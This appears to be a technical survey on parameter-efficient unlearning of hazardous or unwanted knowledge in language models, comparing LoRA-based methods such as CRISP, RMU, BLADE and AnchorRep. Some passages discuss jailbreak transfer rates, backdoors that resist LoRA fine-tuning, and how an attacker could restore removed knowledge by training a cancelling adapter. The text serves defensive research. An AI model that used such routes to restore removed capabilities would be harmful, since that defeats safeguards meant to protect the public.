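*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies a softer version of the idea to the output side of the adapter. It finds the main directions of the benign outputs $W_0\mathbf{x}$ and adds a loss that encourages the adapter's output to be orthogonal to them. Because this is only a penalty, training can still move the adapter's output toward those directions if that lowers the suppression loss enough.

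Constraints on an adapter's input and output protect different things. In the linear example, the benign output is (1, 1, 0), so an adapter that satisfies the output condition may write along $(1, -1, 0)$. Suppose it subtracts that vector from an input in proportion to $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, with $\mathbf{v} = (\tfrac{1}{2}, 0, \tfrac{1}{2})$. The target output becomes (0, 1, 1), and the feature is off. But the benign output becomes $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{3}{2}, 0)$, which halves the feature's reading there. The condition still holds exactly because the component along (1, 1, 0) hasn't changed, even though the benign activation has changed substantially. Constraining the input is a more direct way to keep benign activations in place.

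### Keeping successive removals apart

A developer may need to remove different subjects at different times, with a separate adapter for each. If the adapters act on the same input directions, their effects add up, and a benign input with a component along those directions is changed by their combined effect.

Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, require each new adapter to avoid the input directions that earlier adapters used. After each removal, they find the main input directions of the trained update and subtract them from the projection available to the next adapter, which keeps the removals separate. The method doesn't use benign data, so it protects benign inputs only by preventing the updates from accumulating.

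They tested this on an image classifier with 100 classes, editing its final layer to remove 30 classes one after another. The original model classified 60.4% of images correctly.

| Method after 30 removals | Accuracy on kept classes (%) | Accuracy on removed classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding ordinary adapters together | 12.7 | 0.8 |
| Keeping adapters' directions separate | 58.1 | 53.8 |

The altered model still recognises more than half of the images it should have forgotten, although Rahulamathavan and colleagues describe the unlearning as strong. It does almost as well on the removed classes as on the kept ones, so the method preserved the model largely because it changed so little. Even after only five removals, accuracy on the removed classes was 33.8%.

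Lack of space is part of the explanation. The edited layer has 64 input dimensions and each adapter has rank 4, so at most 16 adapters can have entirely separate directions. The free space stopped shrinking at around the sixteenth removal, and forgetting stopped improving. A language model layer with 4,096 input dimensions could hold 512 separate rank-8 adapters, although directions used by benign text would take up some of that space. It is not known whether forgetting would improve in a language model, because these experiments cover only small image models.

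### Adjusting the retain weight during training

CRISP uses a fixed weight on the retain loss, and Rerouting changes the weight on a preset schedule, so neither responds to the damage that occurs during training. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) sets a limit on the retain loss and adjusts the weight according to whether the loss is above that limit.

Let $L_{\text{ret}}$ be the retain loss, $\varepsilon$ the limit and $g = L_{\text{ret}} - \varepsilon$ the excess. The loss for each forgetting step is

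$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda g + \frac{\rho}{2}\max(0, g)^2,$$

and after each step the weight $\lambda$ changes by this rule:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \begin{cases}\lambda + \rho\lvert g\rvert & \text{if } g > 0,\\ \lambda - 0.1\,\rho\lvert g\rvert & \text{if } g \le 0.\end{cases}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ and a starting weight of 1, exceeding the limit by 2 raises $\lambda$ to 1.2. Falling 2 below the limit at the next step lowers it only to 1.18. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call the increase permanent, but under their update rule it fades slowly. The slow decline is meant to prevent a cycle in which training damages benign knowledge, repairs it, relaxes the weight and damages it again.

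BLADE also takes three training steps on benign data alone before each forgetting step. Its forgetting loss makes the model's next-token predictions on target text more uncertain, and no longer applies to a token once the prediction for that token reaches 70% of the maximum uncertainty.

The retain loss here measures how well the model predicts benign text, so the model's hidden states can change as long as its predictions remain good. This gives the adapter more freedom than CRISP's retain loss does, but it gives weaker protection to anything the benign text doesn't cover. The same weighting rule would work with CRISP's loss in place of $L_{\text{ret}}$. The result would be close to the formal task in the background section, with $\varepsilon$ as the permitted disturbance $\delta$.

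Most of the evidence comes from MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget either the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. On the books, BLADE scored 0.658 for retained knowledge. With $\lambda$ and $\rho$ both set to zero, the score fell to 0.092, even though the three repair steps presumably still ran each time. Like the test of UUE's projection, this experiment removes the protection instead of replacing it with a simpler one, so it shows that the forgetting step needs a retain term but not whether adjusting $\lambda$ helps. A run with $\lambda$ fixed at a well-chosen value would test that.

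A comparison with PDU, an earlier method that raises and lowers its weight at the same rate, suggests that BLADE's weighting rule may help. PDU did slightly better on the news articles, with an overall score of 0.577 to BLADE's 0.544. But when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues quadrupled the set of articles to forget, PDU's score fell to 0.005, while BLADE's stayed above 0.52. PDU also uses a different forgetting loss, which has no upper bound, so the difference can't be attributed to the weighting rule alone.

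BLADE did worst on the news articles. It scored 0.545 on questions about the articles it should have forgotten, compared with 0.324 for a model retrained without them. The articles to forget and those to keep come from the same news source and have very similar word frequencies, with a cosine similarity of 0.957, compared with 0.391 for the books. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues think this overlap makes the task hard. Their explanation fits the small-angle case in the linear example.

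BLADE sets the limit $\varepsilon$ to a multiple of the initial retain loss, 0.85 for TOFU and 3.2 for MUSE. On MUSE, the loss on benign text can therefore more than triple without exceeding the limit. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues haven't tested BLADE on removing a whole subject such as hazardous biology, where they expect that target and benign knowledge may be too entangled for BLADE to separate.

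## What the low-rank adapter contributes and what it costs

CRISP and Rerouting train LoRA adapters, while RMU and SSPU train some of the model's own matrices, so suppression doesn't require a low-rank adapter. An adapter's clearest advantage is its small size. Each MLP block in Llama-3.1-8B has three 4,096 × 14,336 matrices, each with about 58.7 million entries. A rank-8 adapter for one of them has 8 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 147,456 entries, or 0.25% as many.

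### Memory and time

A low-rank adapter greatly reduces the memory needed for training. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, requires storing four values for each trained parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages. At two bytes per value, full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 64 GB, not counting activations. With an adapter, only the small matrices need gradients and running averages, so the total is little more than the 16 GB of frozen weights. Ashuach and colleagues used graphics cards with 49 GB each.

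LoRA saves much less time than memory. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning does three large multiplications, which compute the output, pass the gradient back to the input, and find the gradient for the weights. LoRA avoids only the last, according to the operation counts in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025), so it saves at most about a third of the work.

*LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claims that its LoRA unlearning method uses roughly a tenth of the compute of full fine-tuning. However, its compute formulas compare LoRA on a small set of examples with full fine-tuning on a much larger dataset for more passes. Most of a tenfold saving would have to come from using less data.

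These training runs are short in any case. Zou and colleagues trained Rerouting for 150 steps of 16 examples each, which took 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics card.

### Where the adapters go

Ashuach and colleagues put CRISP's adapters in layers 3 to 9 and tried ranks of 4, 8 and 16. In both models, rank 8 did best for biology and rank 4 for cybersecurity. If the adapters cover every linear matrix in those seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B, rank 8 adds about 4.6 million trained parameters, or 0.06% of the model's total.

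They put the adapters in early layers because previous unlearning work had found those layers more effective, and they didn't test other placements. In the Llama biology run, ten of the 13 SAE layers come after the last adapter. Zou and colleagues instead put adapters in all linear matrices in layers 0 to 20 and computed the Rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20.

A loss at a late layer can train an earlier adapter because the frozen layers between them still pass gradients back. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the hidden state where the adapter acts, let $f$ be the frozen layers after it, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be the reading direction of an active feature at the later layer. The reading is $\mathbf{u}\cdot f(\mathbf{h})$ plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to $\mathbf{h}$ is

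$$\mathbf{g} = J^{\top}\mathbf{u},$$

where $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$. If the adapter adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\mathbf{x}$ directly to the hidden state, the gradients for its two matrices are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\mathbf{g}\,(A\mathbf{x})^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}\mathbf{g}\,\mathbf{x}^{\top}.$$

$B$ starts at zero, so the gradient for $A$ is initially zero and the first step changes only $B$. After that, both matrices train. An adapter in a layer after the one where the loss is measured gets no gradient from that loss, because it cannot affect the activations being measured.

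For example, suppose the frozen layers multiply the hidden state by $J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ and the feature's activation is the second coordinate of the result, so $\mathbf{u} = (0, 1)$ and $\mathbf{g} = (2, 1)$. An early state of $(2, 0)$ becomes $(2, 4)$, so the activation is 4. Training moves the early state against $\mathbf{g}$ until it reaches $(0.4, -0.8)$. The frozen layers map this state to $(0.4, 0)$, so the feature is off.

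The first coordinate of the later state has also fallen, from 2 to 0.4, although the feature doesn't depend on it. The frozen layers compute the feature mainly from the first early coordinate, so training reduces that early coordinate and everything else that depends on it. The retain loss has to prevent this side effect on benign text.

Adapters may also do little in some layers. Zou and colleagues compared the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the start of a harmful answer before and after Rerouting. The states at layer 5 had hardly changed, and large changes began at layer 10, where the first loss applies. The adapters in layers 0 to 5 may therefore have contributed little on that text, although later layers can amplify a small early change.

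### Does low rank protect benign behaviour?

Zou and colleagues say they use LoRA for greater stability and better retention. Their ablations vary the training data and the loss, but none trains the full weights, so they don't test this claim. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues similarly argue that BLADE's low-rank adapters prevent catastrophic changes to the weights.

A rank-8 adapter responds only to an input's components along the eight directions that $A$ can detect. For a random input with 4,096 dimensions, those components make up about 0.2% of the squared length, or about 4% of the length. Most random inputs should therefore pass through almost unchanged.

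Hidden states aren't random, though. The adapter learns directions that are prominent in target text, and related benign text tends to share those directions. Rank also limits the number of directions but not the size of the change, so even the rank-one update in the earlier linear example could move some inputs a long way.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a rank-32 adapter. Under the same training settings, the adapter weights for Mistral-7B grew four times as large as those for other models of that size, and between 30% and 100% of the model's answers were garbled. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its original value returned the weights to a normal size.

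General comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning show that LoRA forgets less but often learns less too. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so it must have learned the tasks considerably better initially.

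Biderman and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in learning with Llama-2-7B. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), their adapters of rank 16 and 64 learned less than full fine-tuning did on code and mathematics, and rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. They found that capturing 90% of the variance in a full fine-tuning update took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

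Unlearning trains a model to remove something, so a method that changes the model less may protect benign knowledge simply because it removes less of the target. Research on backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular phrase, gives some support for this worry. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning erases backdoors better than LoRA, although low rank alone doesn't explain the difference. The forgetting in those experiments was a side effect of training on something else, so a loss aimed directly at the backdoor might work better.

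LoRA doesn't fully prevent forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model fine-tuned on mathematics with plain LoRA had lost about 5.5 points on its earlier abilities by the time its mathematics score peaked.

The evidence on stability is mixed. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), LoRA and full fine-tuning of image models performed equally well on average, but full fine-tuning's results varied about twice as much between random starts, though there were only three starts for each method. The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to its settings, especially the learning rate, which fits Wertheizer and colleagues' trouble with Mistral.

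#### Evidence from unlearning

*LUNE* contains the most direct comparison for unlearning. Liu and colleagues compare their method with Yao-Neg, an earlier one that also fine-tunes on "negative" examples, and report results for a version that trains the full weights and one that uses LoRA. For the LoRA version, they single out four results, each from a different benchmark:

| Measure | Full weights (%) | LoRA (%) |
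|---|---|---|
| General ability retained | 92.2 | 91.1 |
| Questions successfully unlearned | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| Reworded questions resisted | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Success in identifying forgotten training data (lower is better) | 23.4 | 24.2 |

Full fine-tuning is slightly better than LoRA on every measure, including general ability, where LoRA should have the advantage. The differences are small and four results aren't conclusive, but they don't support the idea that low rank protects the model.

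Other comparisons suggest that the loss and the data matter far more than the adapter's low rank. In Ashuach and colleagues' tests, ELM, another unlearning method, trained rank-4 adapters in early layers and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on ordinary biology questions by 14.6 points, whereas RMU, which trains full matrices, lowered it by 9.1. BLADE also uses low-rank adapters, but retained knowledge still collapsed without the retain term.

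Wertheizer and colleagues also retrained Rerouting with LoRA and tested it on harmless requests that look harmful. About 77% of Llama-3's answers and 22% of Mistral's were gibberish. Their own method, which also uses LoRA, produced no gibberish on the same requests. Zou and colleagues had found much less disruption, but most of their harmless requests came from ordinary conversations, which are easier to tell apart from the target data.

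### How much rank is enough?

Liu and colleagues tried ranks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on four benchmarks, and found that unlearning and general ability both improved up to rank 16 and then levelled off. This is evidence that low rank isn't the main protection for general ability, because raising the rank should otherwise have reduced it. They suggest that the smallest adapters lack the capacity for a useful update. General ability may suffer at low ranks because an adapter with too few directions has to make a larger and less precise change to achieve the same removal.

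But their training differs from CRISP's. *LUNE* trains the model to give false answers, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", and has no retain loss. Liu and colleagues describe this as lowering the probability of unwanted answers, but their formula raises the probability of the false ones. Learning to state a particular falsehood may need a different adapter rank than suppressing a feature.

*Recover-to-Forget* (2025), which uses LoRA gradients to estimate an update for the full model, includes a similar test with ranks from 2 to 16. Higher ranks again led to more forgetting. General ability stayed almost flat on two datasets and fell slightly on the other two, including WMDP. Very low ranks limited removal in both studies, but the results differ on whether they also protect general ability.

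CRISP's search never selected rank 16, the highest value available. This is only weak evidence that a low rank is enough to suppress features, because the search didn't isolate the effect of rank.

### Adapting fewer layers

Restricting an adapter to fewer layers is another way to limit its effect, and *AnchorRep* tests this in detail. The method trains a model so that its hidden states for harmful prompts no longer resemble those of a second, frozen model. This is meant to stop attacks developed on one model from working on another. The main loss applies at the middle layer (layer 16 in Llama-3-8B), and the standard version has rank-32 adapters in all 32 layers.

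The table shows the effect of using fewer layers. Attack success is a range because Wertheizer and colleagues used attacks developed on several different models. The refusal figures are for harmless requests that look harmful.

| Adapted layers | Rank | Attack success (%) | Refusals (%) | Garbled answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 32 | 0–2 | 58.3 | 0.2 |
| 16 to 31 | 32 | 12–23 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
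| 12 to 20 | 32 | 31–44 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 14 to 18 | 32 | 12–22 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 16 only | 32 | 18–19 | 30.2 | 1.2 |
| 0 to 15 | 32 | 26–31 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| 12 to 19 | 128 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 1.1 |

At rank 32, adapting fewer layers reduced over-refusal but weakened the defence so much that the model became much easier to attack than it had been before any training. The original model refused 66.1% of these harmless requests, and the attacks succeeded against it only about 2.5% of the time. Lower over-refusal and higher attack success probably both came from a general loss of the tendency to refuse.

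Wertheizer and colleagues first argue that these failures occur because all the layers need to adapt. Early layers determine what reaches layer 16, and later layers must adjust to its altered output. The last row counts against this explanation, because the defence still worked with layers 0 to 11 and 20 to 31 frozen. They conclude that the restricted adapters had too little capacity. Eight layers at rank 128 have the same total rank, 1,024, as 32 layers at rank 32.

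Capacity doesn't fully explain the table either. Five adapted layers did better than nine, and layer 16 alone did about as well as the whole upper half. Some of this could be noise, since the full version refused 58.3% of the harmless requests in one training run and about 38.5% in another with the same settings. Still, the rank-128 result shows that a few middle layers can be enough. Zou and colleagues' version of Rerouting for a model that takes images also needed only three adapted layers, 14 to 16, with the loss applied at layer 16. It cut the success rate of image attacks from 91.0% to 14.3%.

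CRISP's total rank is much smaller, at 56 for biology and 28 for cybersecurity. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a joint search over the adapted layers and the rank would show whether CRISP's early placement is a good choice.

### Sparse updates instead of low-rank ones

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *UNSEEN* that low rank is the wrong restriction for unlearning. Their system defends against scammers who use camera glasses and a language model to identify strangers and manipulate them in conversation. One part of the system makes the model forget particular people. Yu and colleagues think removing such knowledge calls for precise changes to a few local circuits, so the update should be sparse, leaving most weights unchanged.

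They score the inputs to a matrix by their importance for the target data and select a small set $S$ of them. Training then adds a new matrix $\Delta W_S$ that acts only on those inputs:

$$\mathbf{y} = W_0\mathbf{x} + \Delta W_S P_S\mathbf{x},$$

where $P_S$ picks out the selected entries of $\mathbf{x}$. If $S$ contains 1% of the 4,096 inputs to a matrix with 14,336 outputs, that is 41 inputs and 587,776 trained numbers, about four times as many as a rank-8 adapter.

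This update is itself low-rank, with rank at most 41 here, because $\Delta W_S P_S$ has the same form as LoRA's $BA$, with $\Delta W_S$ as $B$ and a fixed $P_S$ as $A$. The main difference is that LoRA learns which input directions to act on, while *UNSEEN* chooses individual coordinates beforehand. Choosing coordinates could be more precise if the unwanted knowledge lies in a few of them, but LoRA's learned directions should fit better if it is spread over many, as facts usually are over neurons.

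Yu and colleagues did not test their argument, and they say explicitly that they offer theoretical merits instead of comparisons with specific baselines. Several of those merits, such as starting from an unchanged model and adding no overhead after merging, apply equally to LoRA. Their ablation removes the whole unlearning module, which raised the scammer's success score from 1.12 to 1.70 on a five-point scale. This suggests that the unlearning helps, but not that a sparse update works better than a low-rank one.

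### Rounding the weights

People who run models on cheap hardware often quantise the weights, rounding them to 8 or 4 bits. Rounding can undo a small change to a weight. Suppose the 4-bit format allows only multiples of 0.1 and unlearning lowers a weight from 0.32 to 0.30. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. An 8-bit format has steps one-sixteenth the size, so the two values would still differ after rounding.

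Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that 4-bit rounding can return an unlearned model to its earlier behaviour. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) proposes LoRA as a remedy because it can be trained at higher learning rates, about $10^{-4}$ compared with $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$ for full fine-tuning, which should make the weight changes large enough to survive rounding.

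The experiments used Llama-2-7B and both MUSE collections, books and news articles. The forgetting loss was Gradient Ascent (GA) or NPO. To protect benign knowledge, the training either included benign text (GDR) or penalised changes in the model's predictions on it (KLR). Every linear layer had an adapter, with ranks from 16 to 128 tested, and the adapters were merged into the weights before rounding.

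The table gives their results for the books. Each cell shows the score at 16 bits, then at 4 bits. Successful unlearning means low scores in the first two results columns and a high score in the last.

| Losses | Trained weights | Reciting the books | Answering questions about them | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 99.7 → 94.8 | 47.1 → 36.4 | 69.6 → 51.1 |
| GA + GDR | All | 0 → 0 | 36.3 → 28.8 | 68.7 → 53.8 |
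| GA + GDR | LoRA | 0 → 0 | 37.7 → 26.4 | 61.9 → 53.2 |
| GA + KLR | All | 0 → 0 | 34.6 → 23.6 | 62.1 → 44.1 |
| GA + KLR | LoRA | 0 → 0.1 | 0 → 0 | 62.2 → 50.3 |
| NPO + GDR | All | 54.6 → 41.2 | 33.4 → 25.6 | 60.1 → 50.2 |
| NPO + GDR | LoRA | 22.7 → 20.3 | 36.6 → 36.6 | 59.7 → 58.1 |
| NPO + KLR | All | 51.4 → 38.7 | 31.2 → 26.0 | 60.3 → 48.5 |
| NPO + KLR | LoRA | 16.8 → 17.0 | 26.5 → 24.3 | 41.8 → 42.0 |

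The LoRA models were more stable under rounding, losing 5.5 points of retained knowledge on average, compared with 13.7 for the models with all weights trained. But these results don't show that rounding reversed the unlearning. After full fine-tuning, the 4-bit models recalled no more of the books than the 16-bit ones, and usually less. Rounding mostly reduced general knowledge, including in the original model, which lost 18.5 points.

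LoRA also removed less in some of the news tests. With NPO and GDR, the 4-bit model scored 37.8 for reciting the articles after LoRA and 23.9 after full fine-tuning.

The proposed explanation is plausible but needs two qualifications. First, rounding doesn't erase every small change. If weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a change of one-tenth of a step pushes about one weight in ten over a boundary, and each of those moves by a full step. Much of the average change survives, with a lot of added noise. Second, low rank doesn't make the changes to individual weights larger, because two updates of the same overall size have the same root-mean-square change per weight, whatever their rank. LoRA's advantage would have to come from larger updates, which the higher learning rate allows. Abitante and colleagues don't report the sizes of the updates or how many weights crossed a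 boundary.

It is therefore uncertain whether CRISP would survive rounding. Its best learning rate was $4 \times 10^{-5}$ in all four settings, lower than either rate that Abitante and colleagues used for LoRA. Ashuach and colleagues didn't test rounded models, though doing so would only require merging the adapter, rounding the weights and repeating the WMDP questions.

### Detaching and merging

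An adapter kept in a separate file at full precision would not be rounded. It would also be easy to switch off, which would restore the original model exactly.

Being able to switch the adapter off is useful to a developer who keeps the model on its own servers. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues mention easier debugging and the ability to reverse a removal that went wrong. A developer could also switch the adapter off for a vetted virology laboratory and leave it on for everyone else, without storing two copies of the model.

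A separate adapter offers no protection against misuse of a model that anyone can download, because a user can run the model without it. The public CRISP adapter for removing baseball knowledge has this weakness. A developer who wants the removal to last has to merge the adapter into the weights and release only the result. The merged model also runs at its original speed.

Even merging the adapter into the model offers no protection if the original weights are already public, as they are for both models in Ashuach and colleagues' experiments. Anyone who wants the virology knowledge can download the original Llama-3.1-8B. For models with released weights, the method is useful only if the developer applies it before the first release.

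After merging, the released matrix still differs from the original by a matrix of rank 8 or less, so another rank-8 adapter, $-\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, would cancel the change exactly. An attacker without the original weights can't calculate that adapter by subtraction and would have to find it, or another that works as well, by training. Relearning tests measure how much training it takes to bring the knowledge back.

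## What the experiments measured

The main evidence for feature suppression by fine-tuning comes from Ashuach and colleagues' comparison of CRISP with two other unlearning methods, RMU and ELM. CRISP did better in most of their tests, but they didn't check whether its choice of features was the reason.

### CRISP against RMU and ELM

Ashuach and colleagues used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which continue a text instead of following instructions. The cybersecurity dataset had 986 entries, fewer than the biology dataset. They tuned each method on half of the WMDP questions and half of the questions on related harmless subjects, and kept the rest for the final test. For cybersecurity, the harmless subjects were high-school and college computer science.

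An automated search tried 200 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best using validation scores on WMDP, the harmless subjects, and a short MMLU with ten questions per subject. The printed formula gives a retention score of zero to a model that loses no benign knowledge, so the search presumably used a slightly different formula. The search did not use fluency to choose settings for CRISP or the other methods.

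Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, introduced ELM, which works on the model's predictions and has no loss on hidden states. They show the original model a passage about the target subject twice, once with an opening that attributes it to an expert and once with one that attributes it to a novice. Comparing the two sets of predictions gives a new target for each next token $x$:

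$$P_{\text{target}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}.$$

Suppose the next word is either "capsid" or "germ", and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The expert opening changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, and the novice opening changes them to 0.3 and 0.7. The novice-to-expert ratios are 0.5 and 1.75, so with $\eta = 1$ the target probabilities are 0.22 for "capsid" and 0.78 for "germ".

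ELM trains low-rank adapters in early layers to match this target. A second loss preserves the original predictions on benign text, and a third keeps the model's writing fluent by training it on passages generated from the target distribution. Ashuach and colleagues tried values of $\eta$ from 500 to 10,000. With exponents that large, the formula as printed puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest ratio, however unlikely that token was at first. This may be one reason ELM's text often broke down in their tests.

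In the biology results, "related subjects" means the high-school and college biology questions. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 short continuations from each model, giving each continuation one score from 0 to 2 for fluency and another from 0 to 2 for staying on topic.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology (%) | Related subjects (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency | On topic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
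| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 68.29 | 76.81 | 61.15 | 1.24 | 1.77 | 56.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 41.44 | 62.17 | 55.31 | 0.25 | 1.24 | 33.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 34.54 | 67.75 | 59.50 | 0.56 | 1.58 | 52.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 30.93 | 74.13 | 60.28 | 0.77 | 1.58 | 60.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 55.26 | 55.27 | 46.30 | 1.07 | 1.78 | 54.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 27.80 | 40.54 | 35.80 | 0.14 | 1.20 | 22.13 |
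| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 27.79 | 48.77 | 42.77 | 0.76 | 1.63 | 51.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CRISP | 29.67 | 54.45 | 46.33 | 0.92 | 1.63 | 56.70 |

On Llama, CRISP removed about 86% of the above-chance score. The score on related biology fell by 2.7 points, or about six of the roughly 227 test questions, which could be due to chance. RMU's drop of 9.1 points, or about 20 questions, is much harder to attribute to chance. On Gemma, RMU and ELM lowered the WMDP score slightly more than CRISP did, but they did much more damage to everything else.

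CRISP's weak point is fluency, which fell by 38% in Llama. The original model's score was also low, at 1.24, probably because it always chose the most likely next token, which tends to make a model repeat itself. In one published example, three models continued the same opening about viral replication. The RMU model's grammar broke down, the CRISP model wrote plain sentences about viral proteins and the cell's metabolism, and the ELM model said it was not going to talk about the subject.

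#### The overall score

The last column is a harmonic mean of the other five, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 100 with higher values better. For CRISP on Llama the WMDP score becomes $100 - 30.93 = 69.07$, and the two ratings become $0.77 \times 50 = 38.5$ and $1.58 \times 50 = 79$, so

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{5}{\frac{1}{69.07} + \frac{1}{74.13} + \frac{1}{60.28} + \frac{1}{38.5} + \frac{1}{79}} = 60.10.$$

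The overall score is a harmonic mean, so it depends most on its lowest component, which here is fluency. Near these values, raising fluency by one point on the 100-point scale increases the overall score about three times as much as lowering WMDP by one point. If RMU's text had been as fluent as CRISP's and nothing else had changed, RMU's overall score would have been 58.50 instead of 52.51. Fluency therefore accounts for about four-fifths of CRISP's lead over RMU on this task.

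That matters because the search ignored fluency. One of RMU's 200 configurations may have produced much better text with slightly worse WMDP results, but the search would not have selected it. The fluency difference is probably real for the models compared. With 100 prompts per model and the published standard deviations, the gap of 0.21 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.37. However, those deviations measure only variation between prompts, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

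The unmodified Llama model scores 56.60 because it does well on everything except forgetting. A model with a chance-level WMDP score and no damage would score about 71.3. CRISP covered about a quarter of the distance between these two scores, which is a smaller improvement than it made on WMDP alone.

Besides reporting an overall score for biology, Ashuach and colleagues plotted WMDP accuracy against related-subject accuracy for all 200 configurations of each method. For both models, the best CRISP configurations scored higher on related biology subjects than the best RMU or ELM configurations at the same level of forgetting.

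#### Cybersecurity and Harry Potter

The margins are narrower for cybersecurity.

| Model | Method | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | Related subjects (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency | On topic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 40.95 | 54 | 61.15 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 61.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 30.78 | 53 | 58.56 | 0.99 | 1.40 | 58.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 33.70 | 55 | 61.15 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 52.47 |
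| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 29.38 | 53 | 58.86 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 61.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 33.90 | 39 | 46.30 | 1.05 | 1.46 | 52.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 28.87 | 29 | 38.71 | 0.76 | 1.36 | 43.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 28.67 | 36 | 44.79 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 44.79 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CRISP | 27.26 | 38 | 46.26 | 0.81 | 1.28 | 49.02 |

The related-subject test has only 100 questions, so one point is one question, and the four Llama results are indistinguishable. On Llama, CRISP removed more of the target knowledge than RMU but lowered the MMLU score by 2.3 points, while RMU did not lower it. Ashuach and colleagues' own plots show similar trade-offs for all three methods on Llama, and for CRISP and RMU on Gemma. The unmodified Gemma model has a higher overall score than any of the altered versions. Its accuracy on the target knowledge started less than nine points above chance, so unlearning could raise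 the overall score only a little but could lower it a lot.

The experiments also tested removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books. On Llama, RMU had the higher overall score, 58.02 against 53.81 for CRISP. CRISP removed more of the knowledge, lowering accuracy from 74.19% to 29.52%, compared with 34.19% for RMU, but its text was less fluent (0.64 against 0.82). On Gemma, CRISP had the higher overall score, 49.30 against 41.59. This test has no related-subject questions, and the published overall scores match the other columns only if MMLU is counted twice. Counting it once doesn't change which method scores higher.

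### Comparisons by other researchers

Every paper in this area has to test competing methods as well as its own, and the results depend heavily on who does the tuning. Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM and RMU on Llama3-8B, the predecessor of the Llama model in the CRISP tests. ELM reduced WMDP biology from 71.2% to 33.3% and MMLU from 62.1% to 57.2%. RMU reduced biology only to 49.4% and lowered MMLU to 40.1%. Ashuach and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with RMU doing better than ELM on every measure in the Llama biology test.

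The two Llama models differ, but probably not enough to explain a reversal this large. On Zephyr-7B, one of the models for which RMU's developers designed their settings, Gandikota and colleagues found similar biology scores for RMU (30.5%) and ELM (29.7%). They also reported that RMU failed to remove Harry Potter from a Llama-2 model despite a large search, but warned that a more thorough search might succeed. In Ashuach and colleagues' test, however, RMU beat CRISP.

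A comparison by people who developed none of these methods would be more informative. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) comes close to this. It proposes an edit to the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and tests CRISP and RMU with and without that edit. The results below are from the tests without it. They cover 18 subjects, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, in the instruction-following versions of the same two models.

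Suslik and colleagues wrote each question in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They also wrote questions on similar topics, such as other fantasy novels when the target was Harry Potter.

| Model | Method | Target, multiple choice (%) | Similar topics, multiple choice (%) | Target, open-ended (%) | Similar topics, open-ended (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | None | 73.3 | 89.2 | 52.3 | 81.9 | 54.2 |
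| Gemma-2-2B-it | RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 7.3 | 46.0 | 50.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 2.1 | 41.9 | 52.6 |
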